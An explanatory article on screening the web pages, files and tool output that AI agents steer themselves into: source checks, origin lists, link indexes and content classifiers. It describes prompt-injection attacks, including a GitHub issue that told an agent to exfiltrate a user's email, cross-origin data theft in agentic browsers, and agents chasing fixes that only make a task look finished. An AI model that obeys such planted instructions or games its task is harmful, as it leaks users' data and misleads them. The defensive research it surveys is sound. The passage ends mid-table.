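# Screening the inputs an AI agent steers itself into before it processes them

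## How an agent's actions decide what it reads next

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening files, sending messages and running code. Every action returns something for the model to read, and what it reads shapes its next action. Input screening means checking that material before the model processes it. Companies that make browsers and coding assistants already ship such checks, because an agent chooses what to read as it works, from places its user has never looked at, and some of the people who write there want to steer it.

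Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a software library fails on her machine. The agent searches the web for the error message and opens a forum thread where several people report the same failure. One reply links to a repository that supposedly holds a fix. The agent follows the link, downloads the code and runs it. The developer chose the task but not the thread, the link or the code, and she may not learn they exist until the agent reports back.

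### One turn of the loop

*WebAgentGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against web agents, sets out this cycle in four equations. With some letters changed, they are:

oₜ = O(eₜ)

sₜ = U(I, sₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = π(sₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = F(eₜ, aₜ)

Here eₜ is the environment at step t (for example, the browser with the forum thread open), and oₜ is the observation, the part of the environment that reaches the agent. I is the user's instruction. U uses the observation to update the agent's internal state sₜ, which holds its memory and the history of the run so far. The policy π is the agent's rule for turning a state into an action aₜ, and F is how the environment responds to that action. In the developer's case, the text of the thread is oₜ, the policy picks "open the link in that reply", the browser loads the repository, and the repository's front page becomes oₜ₊₁. If the policy had picked the library's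 official bug tracker instead, the agent would never have seen the repository.

A *proposed input* is a page that an action would bring in but that the agent has not yet processed. An *input check* is any component that decides whether a proposed input reaches the agent. The timing of the check matters because an input that reaches the agent tends to stay in its context. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), who train agents to repair software, note in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that the input for the next action typically includes all previous turns, with both tool output and the agent's own reasoning. A misleading reply that the agent read at step 5 is therefore usually still part of the model's input at step 50.

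In ReAct, a common agent design, the model chooses its next action after each observation. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) identifies this as a weakness because the model reads untrusted web text and chooses its next action in the same inference step. Telling the agent to ignore what strangers write doesn't solve the problem, since an agent asked to summarise product reviews has to read them.

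If the agent attempted the developer's task a thousand times, a log of everything it read would approximate its *induced input distribution*, the spread of inputs it meets because of how it acts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) formalizes this by defining dₜ(π) as the distribution of states at step t when policy π has chosen all the earlier actions, and d(π) as the average of these distributions over the T steps of the task. Both depend on π, so an agent that goes for the most popular reply will read different things from one that keeps to official documentation, even though both have access to the same web.

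In ordinary supervised learning, a model's outputs don't affect which inputs it receives next. A model that labels photographs will get the same next photograph whether it labels the current one correctly or not. Statisticians assume in this setting that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which lets them use a score on held-out examples to predict performance in use. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that this assumption fails for a learner that acts, because its policy influences its later inputs. The same problem affects tests of input checks. Testing a check on a fixed collection of pages measures its error rate on that collection, but an agent with different habits will bring it different pages, on which the error rate may differ.

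### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell also worked out how bad this can get. Their setting is imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates a task and a learner trains, by ordinary supervised methods, to do what the expert did in each state. Say the learner picks a different action from the expert in a share e of the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, J(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps, and π* is the expert's policy. Then

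J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

Suppose a learner runs for T steps, disagrees with the expert at a rate of e on the expert's path, and can lose at most 1 per step. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, its extra loss could be no more than Te. With compounding, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²e, because no policy can lose more than T in total. For T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound is 1 without compounding and 100 with it. Since 100 is the most that any policy could lose, the theorem rules nothing out at these values, and a learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time on the expert's path may go wrong at every step of its own.

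This is possible because e is an average. A learner that always errs at the first step and never afterwards has a 1% average over 100 steps, but if that first error leads somewhere with no way back, the learner loses all 100 steps. This case is contrived. If the errors are instead spread evenly, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step and still no recovery, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a task in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. For the same T and e, it gives about 29 mistakes.

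The harm from a mistake therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a learner that errs at rate e in the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTe. If the expert could repair any mistake at a cost of 3, the bound in the worked case would be 3. If a mistake can spoil everything that follows, u is of the order of T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions. In the developer's case, opening a useless forum thread has a small u because the agent can close it and try another, but running a stranger's code may have a very large u because it could leak passwords, which can't be undone.

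The theorem covers the worst case for pure imitators, but developers also train many language-model agents with reinforcement learning. Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift directly in software agents. They took two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned software repair by imitating a stronger expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 problems at random and generated 50 runs for each model. They then converted the history at every turn into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computed how far the students' histories were from the expert's. Although the students had been trained to copy the expert, their histories moved away from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, while the distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low. Ten problems is a small sample,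 and distance between embeddings is not the same as error.

In one transcript from that work, a student model spent 29 turns failing to find the faulty code. The expert model, which could see the student's history, then took over and found and repaired the fault. Other agents recover less easily. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. A fixed error rate per step would produce a smoother decline, and the collapses showed no clear link with the agent's context window filling up. One way to reduce the drift is to train agents on the situations that their own actions produce, an approach that *Revisiting DAgger in the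 Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) takes up again.

### When an agent ought to change its own inputs

Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a system receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the shift *auto-induced* when the system's own behaviour causes it. If a crash-prediction model is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the data has shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the model did not cause the snow.

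"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" judges auto-induced shift, in which a system changes its own input data, by whether the change serves the goal the designers had in mind, rather than treating it as a fault in itself. A device that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data when it works, because the drivers brake and avoid the collisions, as its makers intended. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but it can also do so by changing its audience, for instance by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which does not serve the designers' goal.

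Most of the changes an agent makes to its own inputs are welcome. A developer fixing an error wants the agent to move from general search results to pages about her library, and then to pages about her exact error. This becomes a problem when the agent drifts towards inputs that merely make the task look finished. Some fixes on forums only suppress the error message, and an agent rewarded for making the message go away has an incentive to find them.

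Whether a learner acts on such an incentive depends partly on the training procedure. Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero, so that zero is the intended guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one target made the other easier to predict on the next round. A learner trained with plain gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model to reduce its error, did not exploit this loophole. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, exploitation could reach high levels, even though the measure of success had not changed. Retraining an agent on records of its own runs may create the same general kind of loop.

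### Unvetted, manipulative, out-of-distribution

An agent can steer itself into inputs that are troublesome for different reasons. An *unvetted input* is one whose source or content nobody responsible has examined. A *manipulative input* moves the agent away from its assigned task or values by means other than giving it relevant, true information. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike those on which developers trained and tested the agent. An input can have one of these problems without the others, although the most alarming cases have all three, such as an anonymous repository with a planted instruction in an obscure programming language.

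If an anonymous user's forum answer is correct, relevant and plainly worded, its only problem is that nobody has vetted it. The model's training data contains many answers like it.

Suppose instead that the developer's company has reviewed and approved a software vendor's documentation site. On one page, the vendor tells readers with this same error to switch to its paid product and hints, without evidence, that the free library is unsafe. If the agent drops the diagnosis and recommends the purchase, the page has manipulated it, even though a reviewer approved the page and this kind of sales language is familiar.

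By contrast, the company's engineers vouch for a crash record from their own test machine, and every number in it is accurate. But they invented its format, and the model's training data contained nothing like it, so the agent may misread the record badly even though nobody tried to mislead it.

The best-known manipulative inputs are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. One is to hijack the control flow, so that the agent takes actions its user never wanted, often through the user's logged-in accounts. The other is to manipulate the outcome, which can happen even if the agent follows its normal sequence of steps. The vendor's page does something close to manipulating the outcome, but without a planted command.

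Vetting is also difficult because a reviewer who approves a source has not approved everything on it. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on browser agents, notes that a trusted website can load external material containing untrusted content. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes how a single page can mix official product descriptions with text that an attacker may control. That paper assumes site owners are honest, on the grounds that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organisations. This is reassuring about the owners but has no bearing on the people who post reviews and replies on those domains.

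### Where a check can sit and what it can decide

A check can run before the agent takes an action, when little more than an address or a file name is available. It can also run after the content has arrived but before the model processes it. When an automatic check leaves a case in doubt, the case goes to an *overseer* (a person, a trusted model or a team of both) for a decision.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that when the planning model of Chrome's agent proposes visiting a new site, a separate model with no exposure to untrusted web content judges whether the site is relevant to the task before Chrome starts loading the page. The user must also confirm before the agent goes to certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check between retrieval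 and reading in a coding agent that runs on the company's model Claude. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before any of it enters the model's context.

Chrome's prompt-injection classifier fits neither position. It runs in parallel with the planning model and, if it judges a page hostile, stops the actions that would follow. By then the page may already have reached the model. Under the definition above, the classifier works as a check on actions, even though it examines an input.

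An input check has four possible verdicts, including *admit*, which passes the input on unchanged, and *alter*, which passes on a different version. Anthropic's probe, for instance, leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that the agent should treat it as suspect. Chrome's design calls for hiding embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task, though Parker writes that the first version uses a simpler form of gating.

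*Prismata* (2026) is a more thorough case of alteration. It sorts the parts of a page by origin: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or external parties such as advertisers. A separate model, which receives the task description but not the page, decides which origins the task requires, and the system can remove the others from the agent's copy of the page. Cancelling a subscription, for example, shouldn't require anything that other users wrote. The method helps the developer's agent less, because a forum thread is almost entirely user content.

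A screen can *refer* an input, which leaves the decision to an overseer, or *refuse* it, which keeps the input out. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url that has similar options. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to try another way. Even a refusal gives the agent something new to read, because it sees the notice that its step was blocked and chooses its next action accordingly.

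A check's *miss rate* is the share of dangerous inputs it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs it stops.

### Checking what comes in and checking what the agent does

Safe Url checks what the agent gives out, to prevent leaks. Anthropic separates checking inputs from checking actions, and describes its layers as "one for what Claude reads, one for what Claude does." The layer for actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the material the agent has read, so text that fooled the agent can't reach it directly. If a file instructs the agent to send secret keys to an outside address and the agent tries to comply, this layer can block the transmission without having processed the file.

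A check on actions has nothing to block when the harm is a wrong answer. If a vendor's page leads the agent to report wrongly that a free library is beyond repair, the agent has taken only harmless reading steps to get there. Anthropic's action layer reasonably allows file reads and text searches without running its classifier, because they change nothing. But these actions also bring in new material, so the company's input probe scans their results.

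Many actions need both a check on what the agent takes in and a check on what it gives away. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a link also sends the requested address to the website, and that websites commonly log those addresses. An address that the agent composed itself may contain private information from the developer's machine. Before a visit, Chrome therefore checks the site's relevance to limit what the agent takes in, and applies a fixed rule that restricts addresses composed by the model to known, public ones to limit what it can give away.

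Running downloaded code mixes action and input even more thoroughly, because the program acts on the developer's machine and its output then becomes the agent's next observation. Anthropic's default rules treat running code from external repositories as crossing a trust boundary, which the action layer is meant to block. Scanning the program's output would be too late, because the program would already have run.

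## Checking a source before the agent opens it

To keep the developer's agent from ever loading the linked repository, a *source check* has to run while the agent has only an address. The check is fast, and a manipulative page's text can't influence it because the agent hasn't fetched that text yet. But it has very little information, because an address gives only a host and a location on that host, and neither shows whether whoever wrote the page was honest.

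### Origins

Browsers already sort the web into *origins*. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin by three parts of a page's address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number. Two pages in the same folder of one host share an origin, but changing http to https, or dropping the "www" from the host name, produces a different origin. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page can't read data from a page of another origin, so a hostile site open in one tab can't read a bank statement open in the next.

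An agent weakens this protection because it can read both pages and copy text from one to the other. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) read embedded frames that came from a different origin than the page around them. In Atlas, the researchers carried out a complete theft of data from one origin to another. They recommend that people avoid such browsers for now. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Google is attempting roughly this in Chrome.

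The origin is a coarse unit for the developer. On a big code-hosting site, the library's official repository and a stranger's repository normally share one origin, so any rule based on origin has to treat them alike.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's design keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read content from *read-only* origins, and may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. The agent can't access an origin that is on neither list, even when another page embeds it in a frame.

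Before loading a new site, Chrome runs a relevance check to decide whether to add the site's origin to a list. The planning model, which may already have been manipulated by a page it read, proposes the origin. A gating function then approves or rejects it, using a variant of the User Alignment Critic, the model that compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's goal. If the origin is approved, Chrome adds it to the list and begins the navigation. According to Parker, when the critic rejects an ordinary action, the planner gets feedback and makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. The same presumably happens when an origin is rejected.

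The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action. Parker doesn't list this metadata, but it must include the destination if the model is to judge relevance. Google keeps web content from the critic because a page could contain text written to sway it. For example, the forum reply might include a false claim that the library's maintainers endorse the linked repository. The planner has read the reply and may treat the claim as true. If the gating function read it too, the same claim could mislead both models.

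The shielding also hides useful evidence from the gating function, such as ten forum users confirming that the fix works. Parker concedes that the critic has less context, but argues that it also has a simpler job. The shielding is incomplete too, because a planner that has read the thread still chooses what to propose, and anyone who registers a domain can give it a name that sounds relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

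In the developer's case, the forum is clearly relevant to her error, and the agent only needs to read it. With read-only access, the agent could not post there, so a planted instruction to paste her configuration file into a reply would fail. The code-hosting site is also relevant, so the gating function would probably admit it. That would also admit everything hosted on the site, including the stranger's repository.

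It is hard to establish how much of this design Chrome runs. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracks only the read-writable set. Google announced the launch of auto browse, Chrome's agent feature, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading frames from other origins at about that time, which fits a version without a read-only list, though their tests could not identify the cause. Berschadski repeated to business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome confines the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but he did not mention the two sets or say whether the read-only list had been added.

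### OpenAI's link check

Safe Url, OpenAI's safeguard against leaks, uses a link check that the company described in January 2026. It addresses a narrower danger than Chrome's origin lists do. An attacker may trick the agent into requesting a URL that contains private data. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that, in 480 runs, an unprotected assistant that automatically previewed links leaked data with a probability of about 0.89. This is close to a worst case, since the researchers used a small model with 7 billion parameters, put the sensitive data in plain view in its context and gave it a minimal system prompt.

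The defence relies on a web crawler that records public addresses as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. The agent loads the address if it is there; otherwise, the system sends the agent elsewhere or warns the user that the link is unverified. The reasoning is that if the crawler found an address independently of the conversation, the agent is unlikely to have built it from the user's private data.

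OpenAI is explicit that a page whose address matches may still be untrustworthy, misleading or full of harmful instructions. Public addresses can also contain secrets. *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies leaks of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses. But if the crawler has already recorded an address, the agent was not the first to expose what the address contains.

Embrace The Red's blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the first version of the check to December 2023 and a stronger one to around August 2025. According to the post, ChatGPT also appears to treat any address the user types as safe for that session. The researcher who wrote it, and who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the new check a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak through addresses in the index.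 He also warns that a safeguard only helps in products whose developers adopt it, and the earlier version was missing from parts of OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says the check also covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in the Deep Research tool.

A forum thread that has been public for a year is probably in the index, so the developer's agent would load it. A thread started this morning may not be, and the check would hold it up even though it is harmless. The linked repository would load if the crawler had found it, whatever its code does. But if the agent built a search address from the full error message, including the developer's user name and the folders on her machine, that address probably wouldn't be in the index, and the check would correctly stop it.

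### Allowlists, reputation and relevance

A company could instead restrict its agents to an *allowlist*, a fixed list of approved sites. The main drawback is that this blocks safe sites too. OpenAI rejected simple lists of trusted sites partly because people don't visit only the most popular ones. The answer to an obscure software error, for example, is quite likely to be on a site that nobody thought to list.

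Allowlists also admit sources they shouldn't when an entry covers more than its author intended. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that an Anthropic browser extension trusted everything from the company's claude.ai domain, including all subdomains. Koi Security, a research firm, found that a flaw in one subdomain let attackers run their own code there and so reach the extension. Anthropic has since patched the extension. Allowlists also tend to grow, because modern pages load content from many hosts. The sample list for an Amazon shopping agent in *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has to include separate hosts for product images, and it also admits every subdomain of an Amazon advertising domain.

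A *reputation list* blocks sites with a bad history, which may be unfair if a site has since changed hands. A strict list also blocks sites too new to have a history, while a lenient one admits them, including malicious sites that nobody has reported yet. Another approach checks the address itself for suspicious features. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), web agents block addresses on the local network, addresses that use a number instead of a host name, and the browser's own settings pages. These defaults are sensible, but they would also keep the developer's agent away from a test server in her own office. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) uses similar signs more cautiously. Its system flags an address as potentially malicious and lets the flag affect later scoring instead of excluding the page, and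 another model then evaluates the content.

*Task-relevance rules* allow a site if the task requires it. Chrome applies such a rule while the agent works, whereas ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, applies one beforehand. ceLLMate's language model reads only the user's prompt and predicts which sites the agent will need. For each site, it picks the smallest sufficient set of permissions from a menu written by the site's developers or another trusted party. The user confirms the choice, and the permissions stay fixed until she changes them. Since the model sees no web content at this stage, no web page can influence its choice.

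Under this rule, ceLLMate grants access for "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but not for "purchase a coffee maker", which names no site. The developer's request to find out why a library fails doesn't name one either. People often turn to an agent because they don't know where the answer is, and a rule that requires the site in advance can't help them much.

The pages that relevance rules wrongly admit are more worrying, because relevant pages may be more dangerous. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measured how a retrieved page affects a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of refusal fell from 0.834 to 0.181 after the agent fetched a page on the subject of the request, but only to 0.770 after it fetched an unrelated page of the same length in the same way. In a model with 14 billion parameters, it fell from 0.921 to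 0.303 with the relevant page and to 0.790 with the unrelated one. These are small, older models, and stronger ones may behave differently. But in this experiment, a relevance rule would have blocked the unrelated page and admitted the one that reduced refusal far more.

The table shows how each rule would probably treat the developer's two pages, if the repository is on a large code-hosting site.

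| Rule | Forum thread | Linked repository |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of official documentation | Refuses it, even if the answer is correct | Refuses it |
| The same allowlist plus the code-hosting site | Refuses it | Admits it, along with every other repository there |
| Reputation list | Admits it if the forum is well known | Admits it on the strength of the host's record |
| Relevance, judged during the task | Admits it | Admits it |
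| Relevance, fixed from the prompt | Refuses it until the user names the forum | Refuses it until the user names the host |

None of these rules lets the agent open the useful thread while blocking the risky repository. ceLLMate's rules match patterns in addresses, so they could in principle approve individual repositories instead of whole hosts. Someone would still have to decide which repositories to approve.

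### Redirects and shared sites

Many reputable sites have links that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. If only the requested address is checked, the agent can end up on an unchecked page. OpenAI cites this as another reason why lists of trusted sites fall short. Link-shortening services create the same problem because they hide the destination until someone follows the link. The solution is to check every address along the way. Chrome uses the same critic to review the planner's proposals and a page's own attempts to move to a new origin, and ceLLMate intercepts every request the browser makes, including those caused by redirects.

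User-written content is harder to screen, because approving a site's owner doesn't vet the other people who post there. The same problem affects WebMCP, which lets websites offer functions directly to agents. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports a warning from Google's developers that even a trusted tool can return malicious instructions posted by a site's users.

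Meng and colleagues analyse a real attack that resembles the developer's situation. A user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone could post issues there, and this one contained instructions to fetch the user's private email address from Hacker News, where she was logged in, and pass it to the attacker's site. No relevance rule would have blocked the issue page, because the user had asked for it by address. But such a rule could have limited the damage by blocking Hacker News and the attacker's site, which her request gave no reason to visit. The block has to cover every route, though. When Meng and colleagues stopped a test agent from navigating to Hacker News directly, it got there through a search engine.

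### Between the check and the reading

Even a correct verdict can go out of date if the source changes before the agent opens it. Security engineers call this a gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which tend to assume that nothing has changed between one action and the next. Of 66 benchmark tasks in banking, travel and office work, 56 contained a possible gap of this kind. This count does not measure how often an attacker would succeed in exploiting one.

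*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a web page can keep changing while the model works out its next step, so the agent's click may land on a page that differs from the one it looked at. Browsers give agents no way to check a page and act on it in a single indivisible step, which leaves a gap between the two. The paper proposes looking for relevant changes immediately before each action, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

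A source check leaves a longer gap before the agent reads the page, because it happens before the page loads. Chrome keeps its origin lists for the whole session, so an approval from the first minute would also cover what the site publishes in the fortieth. An entry in OpenAI's index shows that an address was public when the crawler found it, but the page may have changed many times since. The owner of the linked repository could put up harmless code, wait until people recommend it and then replace it. If a reviewer has approved one version of the code, software can confirm that the download is identical to it. That doesn't work for a forum thread, which changes with every reply.

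Pages also differ between visitors. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the agents they tested read the user's personalised, logged-in version of pages, although Atlas's Agent Mode required a setting to do so. A crawler without an account gets only the public version. A malicious site can also deliberately show crawlers a clean page and agents a different one.

### Published figures, and the person who gets the warning

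Google and OpenAI don't give a refusal rate, a false alarm rate or an estimate of losses avoided in their posts about these checks. Parker says the success rate of automated attacks guides Chrome's engineers, but doesn't report the rate. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an artificial web of thousands of simulated sites for testing auto browse, and mostly covers how the company built it.

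The nearest figures come from research prototypes. Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate's policies blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark with instructions planted in comments and issues, and that the sandbox increased running time by 7.25% to 15%. The best models chose the right permissions in more than 94% of cases. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes any of it to a different origin. It cut violations on their own benchmark to zero and slowed the agent by 2.07% to 5.79%. That result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark counts transfers between origins, which are exactly what SOPGuard interrupts.

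*SPIDES*, which proposes a rival system, tested SOPGuard on two harder cases. In a harmless task that moved information between two sites, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. In an attack on a single social network, a private message contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. Both places belonged to the same origin, so SOPGuard allowed the transfer, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. The researchers picked these cases to expose a weakness, so the figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. They do show that an origin rule can consistently flag harmless transfers between sites and miss harmful ones within a site.

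A user would have had to answer each of those 33 requests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which people did not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and frequent permission requests wore them down and made their behaviour less secure. OpenAI also expects frequent false alarms to train people to click through. The developer can't tell from OpenAI's warning about an unlisted address whether it is a forum thread from this morning or a link built to steal her password. If the first five warnings of the week turn out to be about new threads, she will probably approve the sixth without reading it.

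## Classifying retrieved content before the agent reads it

A source check that allows the forum also allows every reply on it, including dishonest ones. Once the agent has retrieved the thread, software can examine the replies before the agent's model processes them. A *content classifier* is a model that reads a retrieved input and scores it for manipulation. It has far more information to work with than a source check, but it is also easier to attack, because whoever wrote the page to fool the agent can write it to fool the classifier too.

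### From a page to a verdict

A classifier can work from any of the forms in which browser agents receive pages: HTML, a plain-text version called Markdown, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (the outline of labelled elements that browsers supply to screen readers). Some classifiers also receive the user's task, which helps because a request for a password is normal if the user asked to log in but suspicious if they asked for a summary.

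The form in which a classifier receives a page affects which attacks it catches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, rendered their test pages in all four forms and confirmed that each planted instruction survived in every one. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, still flagged only 73.7% of the attacked pages in its best text form. It caught 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text forms counted, but this rule also gives harmless pages three chances to trigger an alarm.

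Whatever it reads, the classifier computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, offer a simple example. One part of their detector measures how sharply brightness changes at each point of a screenshot and then takes the variance of those changes, φ(x), over the whole image x. Two ordinary screenshots scored 17,360 and 16,822, while two attacked ones, which had less varied detail, scored 457 and 2,672. The detector treats x as suspicious if φ(x) < τ, where the researchers choose τ so that

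P(φ(x) < τ | x is harmless) ≤ α.

They set α at 0.05, which gave τ = 4,450. The calculation uses only a sample of harmless pages, so it limits false alarms on that sample but doesn't limit the miss rate.

SnapGuard also extracts the text from the screenshot and searches it for phrases used to request clicks, passwords or a change of task. The text search alone caught 49% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. Adding the brightness rule raised detection to 66% and false alarms to 9%, and on screenshots of whole pages the false alarm rate was 14%. Even if a developer limits each component to 5% false alarms, the combination can exceed 5%.

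*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates two questions about such scores: whether attacks generally score higher than harmless text, and whether any threshold blocks enough attacks without stopping too much legitimate work. A detector can do well on the first and still be unfit for use because it has no such threshold.

### Patterns, small models and reasoning guards

The classifiers that use the least compute contain no trained model. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a filter that searches incoming text for six families of patterns, including attempts to override earlier instructions, impersonate an authority or hide text in a page's code. Each match adds a severity score, and the filter uses the total to decide whether to allow the text, send it for review or block it. A reviewer can see which phrase matched. But an attacker can avoid a match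 by rephrasing, and a forum post that quotes a well-known attack to warn people about it will also match.

A small classifier learns its own patterns from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a text model with 0.8 billion parameters, on pairs of pages. Most of the pairs started as real pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection word for word, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a control copy without the injection. These matched copies prevent a common shortcut. If the attacked examples came from scam sites and the clean ones from newspapers, a classifier could score well just by telling the two kinds of site apart.

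For an attacked page x⁺ and its control x⁻, training minimises

L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

Here f is the classifier's raw score. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and it pushes the attacked page's score up and the control's score down. Softplus is close to zero for very negative numbers and grows steadily for positive ones. The last term therefore penalises the classifier unless the attacked page outscores its own control by about m or more, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

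*Reasoning guards* are larger models that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. *WebAgentGuard* trains two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which receive the user's task, the page's code and a screenshot. GPT-5 generated the training pages, covering 164 topics and 230 visual styles, and the researchers inserted instructions from a public dataset at random positions. The guards first learned to imitate analyses that GPT-5 had written for 1,921 examples. Reinforcement learning on 3,454 further examples then rewarded correct verdicts in the required format. Instructions placed at random may be easier to spot than ones an attacker has tailored to the page.

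A company could also prompt a leading general-purpose model to act as the classifier. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models this way and found that most did well on either missed attacks or false alarms, but not both. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of attacked pages but flagged 14.3% of clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of the attacks but flagged only 4% of clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for more than a quarter of the pages, so a developer would have to decide whether to treat a refusal as an alarm.

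The models that run agents recognise most injections, but they sometimes follow ones they can recognise. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. This is a good argument for using a separate classifier that has no user task to carry out, rather than leaving detection to the agent's own model.

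### WebSentinel's two steps

A long page can contain one hostile comment among hundreds of harmless ones. To find it, *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first extracts the parts of the page where an attack might be, then checks each part against the rest of the page.

WebSentinel first extracts eight types of segment: forms, duplicated elements, pop-ups, comments, issues on the code-hosting platform GitLab, emails, messages, and code that alters the pixels on screen. Fixed patterns in the page code are enough to find most of these types, but pop-ups vary too much. In a set of 70 clean pages, patterns found only 1% of the pop-ups, a language model with a basic prompt found 65%, and one with a carefully written prompt found them all.

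In the second step, another language model receives one segment together with a shortened copy of the page. Its prompt lists specific checks:

- whether the segment duplicates an existing element or serves a purpose that another part of the page already serves
- whether it contains misleading or coercive instructions
- whether it collects sensitive data without good reason

A second login form on a page that already has one would fail WebSentinel's check, even if it contains no suspicious words. WebSentinel flags the page if any segment fails and reports which one, so a developer could remove one comment and keep the rest of the thread.

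Wang and colleagues tested the system on 3,698 attacked pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages. With GPT-4o in both steps, it missed 0% to 1.2% of attacked pages, depending on the attack, and falsely flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of clean pages, depending on the type of page. Its overall accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 87.1% for the best existing method.

The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time and tested what remained against an attack that adds deceptive forms or elements to a page, and on 76 clean pages.

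| Version of WebSentinel | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.2% | 1.3% |
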